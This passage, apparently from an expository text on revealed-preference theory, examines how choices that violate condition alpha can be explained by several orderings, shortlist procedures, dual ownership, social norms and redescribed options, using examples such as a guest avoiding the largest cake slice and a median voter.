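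We can now form a menu from these 100 candidates and the top candidate of each ordering that ranks z above the other 99, adding others until z is the median. None of the orderings explains the choice of z from this menu. If an ordering ranks z above the other 99, its top candidate is on the menu and ranks above z. Every other ordering ranks at least one of the 99 above z.

Xu's lower-median rule also covers menus of even size. Any list of orderings that explains the rule must still explain its choices from menus of odd size, so with 10,000 options the list again needs at least 9,401 orderings.

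### What the shortest list leaves out

The short list for the second-largest rule does not look like an account of good manners, because no ordinary idea of politeness would lead a guest to rank four slices 2, 1, 4, 3, or to switch rankings when the plate holds exactly one of the two largest. In their 2001 discussion paper, Kalai and colleagues write that their construction "bears no resemblance" to the intuitive explanations for Sen's guest and for Daniel McFadden's example of restaurant customers who order the second-cheapest wine because they think the cheapest is undrinkable. Both explanations add information to the description of the options, such as how greedy a choice looks or how good the wine is. An observer who sees only the choices cannot add this information.

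They accept Sen's argument against purely internal consistency. If they knew that the guest wanted to avoid seeming greedy, they would reject an explanation by several orderings even if r(c) were low. They recommend their method mainly when an observer lacks such knowledge.

They also call their approach crude because it counts the orderings without specifying when each one applies. The explanation of the diner's choices appeals to us partly because he has only two orderings, but also because one fact, whether frog's legs are on the menu, determines which one he uses. Two orderings with no simple rule for switching between them would be much less convincing. Some later models restrict the switching. In Giarlotta and Petralia's *Context-sensitive rationality* (2023), for instance, each ordering belongs to an option, and an ordering can explain a choice only if its option is on the menu.

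Kalai and colleagues suggest that a voter who follows the median rule may have two directly opposed orderings and try to balance them in every choice. Their own model cannot express this, because it explains each choice by a single ordering.

Other models combine several preferences in one decision. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, treat a person as several selves whose preferences together determine each choice. They find that without a limit on the number of selves, the model typically has no testable implications, even for an observer who knows exactly how the preferences combine. They measure irrationality by how often a person violates alpha. In the working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), they show that under an extra assumption about how the preferences combine, five "reasons" are generally enough for every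 "mistake".

Counting violations and counting orderings can give very different measures of inconsistency. With ten slices, the cake-taker changes her choice whenever the largest slice is removed from any of the 968 menus of three or more slices. Measured by violations, she is about as inconsistent as a person can be, but four orderings are enough to explain all her choices.

### Finding the shortest list

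An observer who accepts a list of orderings as an explanation may still be unable to find the shortest list. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, approach this problem by asking which menus can share an ordering. If the person chooses x from one menu and y from another that also contains x, an ordering that explains both choices must rank y above x. A group of menus can share an ordering exactly when these comparisons do not form a cycle. So r(c) is the smallest number of groups into which the observer can sort the menus without creating a cycle within any group.

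Apesteguia and Ballester (2010) prove that this problem is NP-complete when the record may cover any collection of menus. A proposed list of orderings is easy to check but can be very hard to find. Their proof treats K, the permitted number of orderings, as part of the input, so it does not settle how hard the problem is when K is fixed. When K = 1, the problem is easy because the observer only has to look for cycles.

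Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, shows that deciding whether K orderings can explain a record of choices is NP-complete for every K of two or more. Demuynck's 2010 working paper gives a short argument for the step from K to K + 1. Suppose we add a new option to every menu in a record, and the person never takes it. We then add one more menu that contains every option, and from this menu she takes the new one. The ordering that explains this last choice ranks the new option first, so it explains none of the other choices. The remaining K orderings must therefore explain the whole original record, which was already a hard problem.

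The problem appears to be easier if the observer sees the choice from every menu. Apesteguia and Ballester show that trying every possible list then takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the number of menus but far more slowly than an exponential. The growth is this slow partly because it is measured against a record that is already long, as fifteen options form 32,767 menus. The search is still impractical for quite small sets, since there are about 10⁵⁹ lists of nine orderings on ten options.

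Condition gamma makes the task much easier. If a person satisfies it, she chooses x from the union of all the menus from which she chooses x, and an ordering that explains this choice also explains her choice from each of those menus. The observer then has at most N menus to sort into groups. The cake-taker violates gamma, so this shortcut does not apply to her, but an observer who knows that she follows the second-largest rule can get a shortest list directly from Kalai and colleagues' construction.

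## How the violations of alpha differ

The guest who avoids the largest slice, the voter who picks the middle candidate and the diner who changes his order when he hears about frog's legs all violate alpha, but on different menus. These menus determine which weaker conditions each person's choices still satisfy, and so which models can explain them.

### Where the choice changes

Under the second-largest rule, if a host removes some slices but leaves the one the guest chose and at least one other, she changes her choice if and only if he removed the largest slice.

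Under the median rule, no single option has this effect. With nine candidates, the median has four on each side. If some of the others withdraw and an odd number of candidates remain, the voter's choice stays the same if equal numbers withdrew from the left and the right, and changes otherwise. Two withdrawals from the far left are therefore enough to change it.

Counting violations does not always reveal this difference. The slice the cake-taker chooses from eleven appears on 1,023 smaller menus, and she rejects it on 511 of them. The median of eleven candidates appears on 511 smaller menus of odd size, and the voter rejects it on 260. Both proportions are about half, but they diverge on larger menus. With 101 options, the cake-taker's proportion is still about half, while the voter's is about 84%.

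Xu's Constrained Contraction Consistency does distinguish these cases. The reference option, whose presence keeps alpha in force, is the largest slice for the cake-taker and frog's legs for the diner. Xu's lower-median chooser has no such option. Number four slices from 1, the largest, to 4, the smallest. She takes 3 from the full plate, but 2 from {1, 2, 3} and 4 from {3, 4}. Both of these choices violate alpha, because slice 3 is still available. Every slice is on at least one of the two smaller menus, so none can be the reference option.

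### Shortlists

In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), Manzini and Mariotti model a person who makes a shortlist and then chooses from it. She applies two criteria, always in the same order. The first removes every option that it ranks below something else on the menu, and the second selects one option from the rest. Neither criterion may rank x above y and also y above x, but either may leave some pairs uncompared.

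In their example, an arbitrator chooses among three allocations. Allocation c Pareto-dominates a, meaning that it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The arbitrator thinks a is fairer than b, and b fairer than c. She first removes dominated allocations, then picks the fairest of the rest. When all three are available, she removes a because c dominates it, then picks b because it is fairer than c. When only a and b are available, she picks a, which violates alpha. Her choices from pairs form a cycle: a over b, b over c, and c over a.

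Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function comes from some shortlist procedure exactly when it satisfies Expansion, which is condition gamma, and Weak WARP. Weak WARP weakens the weak axiom of revealed preference, which is equivalent to alpha when a person takes one option from each menu. Under Weak WARP, if she takes x from {x, y} and from a larger menu containing both, she does not take y from any menu in between.

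Anyone who uses shortlists satisfies both conditions:

- Expansion: if she takes x from two menus, nothing on either beats x by the first criterion. Any option on the shortlist for their union would also be on the shortlist for the menu it came from, so the second criterion does not rank it above x. Nothing removes x, and she takes it from the union.
- Weak WARP: if she takes x from {x, y}, one of the criteria ranks x above y. If she also takes x from a larger menu, nothing there beats x by the first criterion, so x is on the shortlist for every menu in between. On each of those menus, x removes y in one round or the other.

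For the converse, the observer builds the criteria from the choices. The first ranks x above y if the person never chooses y from a menu containing x. The second ranks x above y if she chooses x from {x, y}. Let x be her choice from some menu S. The first criterion cannot remove x, because she chose x from S. Suppose some z in S also survives the first round and she chooses it from {x, z}. Because z survives, for each other option in S there is a menu containing it from which she chooses z. By Expansion, she chooses z from the union of those menus, which includes all of S. Since she also chooses z from {x, z}, Weak WARP implies that she does not choose x from S, which is a contradiction. So every option she chooses over x in a pair is removed in the first round, and the second criterion selects x.

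Manzini and Mariotti also show that anyone who violates alpha displays at least one of two simpler patterns: her choices from pairs form a cycle, or she passes over an option that she would choose in a pair against each of the others on the menu. Cycles are common in experiments. In one from 1991 that Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64% of subjects showed at least one cycle among three options. Shortlists can explain cycles but not the second pattern, and longer sequences of criteria can't explain it either. If an option x is chosen over every other option in pairs, the first criterion that separates x from a given rival must favour x, so no criterion can remove x.

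The cake-taker's choices show only the pattern that shortlists cannot explain. She takes the smaller of any two slices, so her choices between pairs contain no cycles. The smallest slice beats every other slice in a pair, but she never takes it from a plate of three or more. Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, found the same pattern with three options for the median rule and for one version of the diner's rule.

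The norm that Xu's guest follows differs from a shortlist criterion, although the guest also works in two stages, first setting aside what the norm forbids and then taking the best of the rest. *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Maximization* (Horan, 2012) mentions politeness among the things that two shortlist criteria might represent, but a shortlist criterion compares options two at a time. If it removes slice 1 because slice 2 is there, and slice 2 because slice 3 is there, it also removes slice 2 from the plate of three. The norm against taking the largest slice removes only slice 1 from that plate.

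### One preference for small menus, another for large ones

In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) assign each menu to one of two preferences. Under what they call monotone ownership, if adding options to a menu moves it from one preference to the other, adding more options never moves it back. For example, a parent might let a child decide when there are few options and take over when there are many.

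A choice function fits this model exactly when it satisfies a condition called Weak-alpha. If shrinking a menu changes the choice even though the old choice is still available, Weak-alpha requires that no further shrinking produce another such change. A chain of ever smaller menus can therefore contain at most one violation of alpha.

No single preference can explain both choices in a violation of alpha, so each violation requires a switch from one preference to the other. Monotone ownership allows only one switch along a chain, so the model implies the condition.

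To prove the other direction, we sort the menus into two groups. A menu is in the small group if there are no violations of alpha among its subsets, including the menu itself, and in the large group otherwise. Alpha holds within the small group by construction. It also holds within the large group, because if two menus there violated alpha, the smaller one would contain a further violation, and Weak-alpha rules that out.

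Each group then has its own preference. In the small group, x ranks above y if the person chooses x from {x, y}. Alpha ensures that if she chooses an option from a small-group menu, she also chooses it over each other option on that menu when offered just the two. In the large group, x ranks above y if she chooses x from some large-group menu that contains y. This cannot rank x above y and also y above x. Suppose she chose x from one large-group menu and y from another, with both options on both menus. The union of the two menus is also in the large group, and her choice from it is on at least one of them. By alpha, she chooses the same option from that menu, so it must be x or y. It is therefore on the other menu too, and alpha makes it her choice there as well, which contradicts her having chosen differently from the two menus.

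The same argument rules out longer cycles, so the preference for large menus always extends to an ordering, but the preference for small menus may contain cycles. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi remark that this fits the parent and child, since one expects the parent to be more rational.

Weak-alpha is stricter than Weak WARP. If a person chooses x from a large menu, y from a smaller menu within it that contains x and y, and x again from {x, y}, she violates alpha twice along one chain of nested menus.

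### The three rules compared

| Rule | Alpha | Gamma | Weak WARP | Weak-alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Second-largest | fails | fails | holds | fails with four or more options |
| Lower median | fails | fails | fails with four or more options | fails with four or more options |

With three slices, the second-largest rule violates both alpha and gamma, and the lower-median rule gives the same choices in that case. The diner chooses fish over steak and fish over frog's legs, but chooses steak when all three are on the menu, which also violates both conditions.

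The diner violates gamma only because he dislikes frog's legs. Suppose that whenever frog's legs were on the menu, he ranked steak first, frog's legs second and fish third. He would then choose fish over steak, steak over frog's legs, frog's legs over fish, and steak from all three. These choices satisfy gamma, and a shortlist can explain them. The first step eliminates fish if frog's legs are available and frog's legs if steak is available, and the second selects fish over steak if both remain.

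The restaurant rule satisfies Weak-alpha because the diner's choice can change only when frog's legs are removed from the menu, which can happen only once. Weak-alpha implies Weak WARP, so the rule satisfies both.

The cake-taker satisfies Weak WARP for a different reason. If she takes x from {x, y}, then y is the larger slice. If she also takes x from a plate with more slices, including y, then y must be the largest slice on that plate. So y is also the largest on every plate in between, and she doesn't take it from any of them.

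Weak-alpha fails for her once there are four slices. She takes 2 from {1, 2, 3, 4}, 3 from {2, 3, 4} and 4 from {3, 4}, which violates alpha twice in one chain of nested sets. To explain these choices with Kalai and colleagues' orderings P and Q, an observer has to apply P to {3, 4}, Q to {2, 3, 4} and P again to the full plate. Because weak-alpha fails, any other pair of preferences would also require switching back.

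The lower-median chooser takes 3 from {1, 2, 3, 4}, 2 from {1, 2, 3} and 3 from {2, 3}. She violates both conditions because she leaves slice 3 and then returns to it as the menu shrinks. As the menu loses its largest slices, the cake-taker moves steadily to smaller ones, while the lower-median chooser can move either way, depending on which side loses more options.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also study a looser arrangement, in which one ordering decides every pair and either ordering may decide any larger menu. This arrangement cannot explain either rule once there are four slices. The choices from pairs fix one ordering as "smaller is better". That ordering never explains a choice from three or more slices, so the other ordering would have to explain all of those choices. For the cake-taker, it would have to rank 2 above 3 on the full plate and 3 above 2 on {2, 3, 4}. For the lower-median chooser,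 the choices from {1, 2, 3} and the full plate lead to the same contradiction.

The diner satisfies Weak-alpha but not gamma, so monotone ownership explains some choices that no shortlist can. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi show that a shortlist can also explain choices that monotone ownership cannot. Their example has five options, x₁, x₂, x₃, d and e. The first criterion ranks d above x₁ and x₂, and e above x₁. The second ranks all five in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, d, e.

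- From {x₁, x₂, x₃}, nothing drops out in the first round, and the person takes x₁.
- If e is added, it removes x₁, and she takes x₂.
- If d is added as well, it removes x₂, and she takes x₃.

All three choices are available on all three menus, so each step back down this chain violates alpha. No preference can explain more than one of the choices, so any two preferences leave at least one choice unexplained, however an observer assigns them to menus. The person uses only two criteria, but she combines them on every menu, whereas Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's model applies one preference at a time.

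### Norms chosen after the fact

Shortlists and monotone ownership both rule out some choices, so observed choices can count against them. Bossert and Suzumura's model rules out choices only if the observer specifies the norm first.

In the apple example, let S be the menu of taking nothing (x) or the last apple (y), and let T be the same menu with a second apple (z). The norm consists of the single pair (S, y), which forbids taking y from S. Bossert and Suzumura count a choice as evidence of preference only over the options that the norm permits. When the guest chooses x from S, she does not reveal a preference for x over y, because the norm forbids y there. When she chooses y from T, where the norm forbids nothing, she reveals that she likes y at least as much as x and z. A ranking with y at the top fits both choices. When one option is chosen from each menu, their theorem for orderings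 implies that, for a given norm, some ordering fits the choices exactly when these revealed comparisons never form a cycle.

If the observer instead writes the norm after seeing the choices, and forbids every option the guest did not take, every ordering fits the choices, including one that ranks taking nothing above taking any apple. Under that ordering, the guest took an apple from T only because the norm forbade her to take nothing when there were two apples.

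An observer can explain far fewer patterns of choice if he has to fix the norm in advance. There are 20,736 ways to choose one option from each menu formed from four slices. An observer who can write any norm afterwards can explain all of them. If he knows the sizes and fixes the norm against taking the largest slice in advance, he can explain only six, one for each ranking of the other three slices.

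Bossert and Suzumura take the norm as given in their theorems, but they do not recommend arbitrary norms. Sen described a similar procedure in 1997, in which a person first restricts herself to a permissible set of options and then looks for a maximal one within it.

The alternative is to leave the particular norm open but restrict its type, as Baigent recommends in *Choice, norms and revealed preference*. Xu infers the norm from the choices but requires that it forbid the top option in some ordering and that the same ordering rank the rest. An observer who does not know which slice is largest can then explain 24 of the 20,736 choice functions on four options, one for each possible order of size. Ordinary maximization of a single ordering also explains 24, so the second-largest rule is as easy to refute here as the standard theory.

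### Options described after the fact

Redescribing the options runs into the same difficulty. Lahiri showed in 2002 that placing the options in a larger space can always rationalize choices that look suboptimal. This result defends the cake-taker, but it is also a warning, because the larger space can simply label every option with its menu. "The medium slice from a plate of three" and "the medium slice from a plate of two" are then different options. Since no option appears on more than one menu, no choice can violate alpha, and an ordering that ranks all the chosen options above all the others fits any behaviour.

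Choices are harder to explain when the way of describing the slices is fixed in advance. Rank from the top can explain the cake-taker's choices but not those of the lower-median chooser, who takes the second largest of three slices but the third largest of four, although both ranks are available each time. To explain her choices, the observer needs the description "the middle one".

Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that a modeller should correct a description that leaves out a person's motives, whether or not alpha fails. An observer who adds a motive only after finding a violation is choosing the description to protect the theory. If the guest worries about seeming greedy, the description of every plate should include that worry, even when her choices from that plate already fit an ordering.

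*Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List 2013) turns this into a testable model. The observer lists the properties that might matter, which can include relations between an option and its menu. In one example, a fruit is "polite" to take if it is not the last of its kind. The person ranks bundles of these properties. Someone who cares first about politeness and then about size takes an apple when offered two small apples and one big banana.

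If the list contains only size and politeness, the model predicts that she will take a small banana from a basket of two small bananas and one big apple, because the available bundles are the same as before. If she takes the big apple, no ranking of the bundles fits her choices, and the observer learns that the list is too short. Perhaps she likes apples. If the list instead contained a separate property for every basket, no bundle would occur in two baskets, and the observer could not use her choice from one basket to predict her choice from another.

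Even a sensible list may allow several explanations of the same choices, and Dietrich and List stress that these can lead to different predictions for new menus. They suggest choosing among them by parsimony and by evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons. If the observer has seen a guest choose only from three slices, "not the largest" and "the middle one" fit her choice of the medium slice equally well. If she explains why she took it, he can predict whether she will take the second or the third largest from a plate of four.
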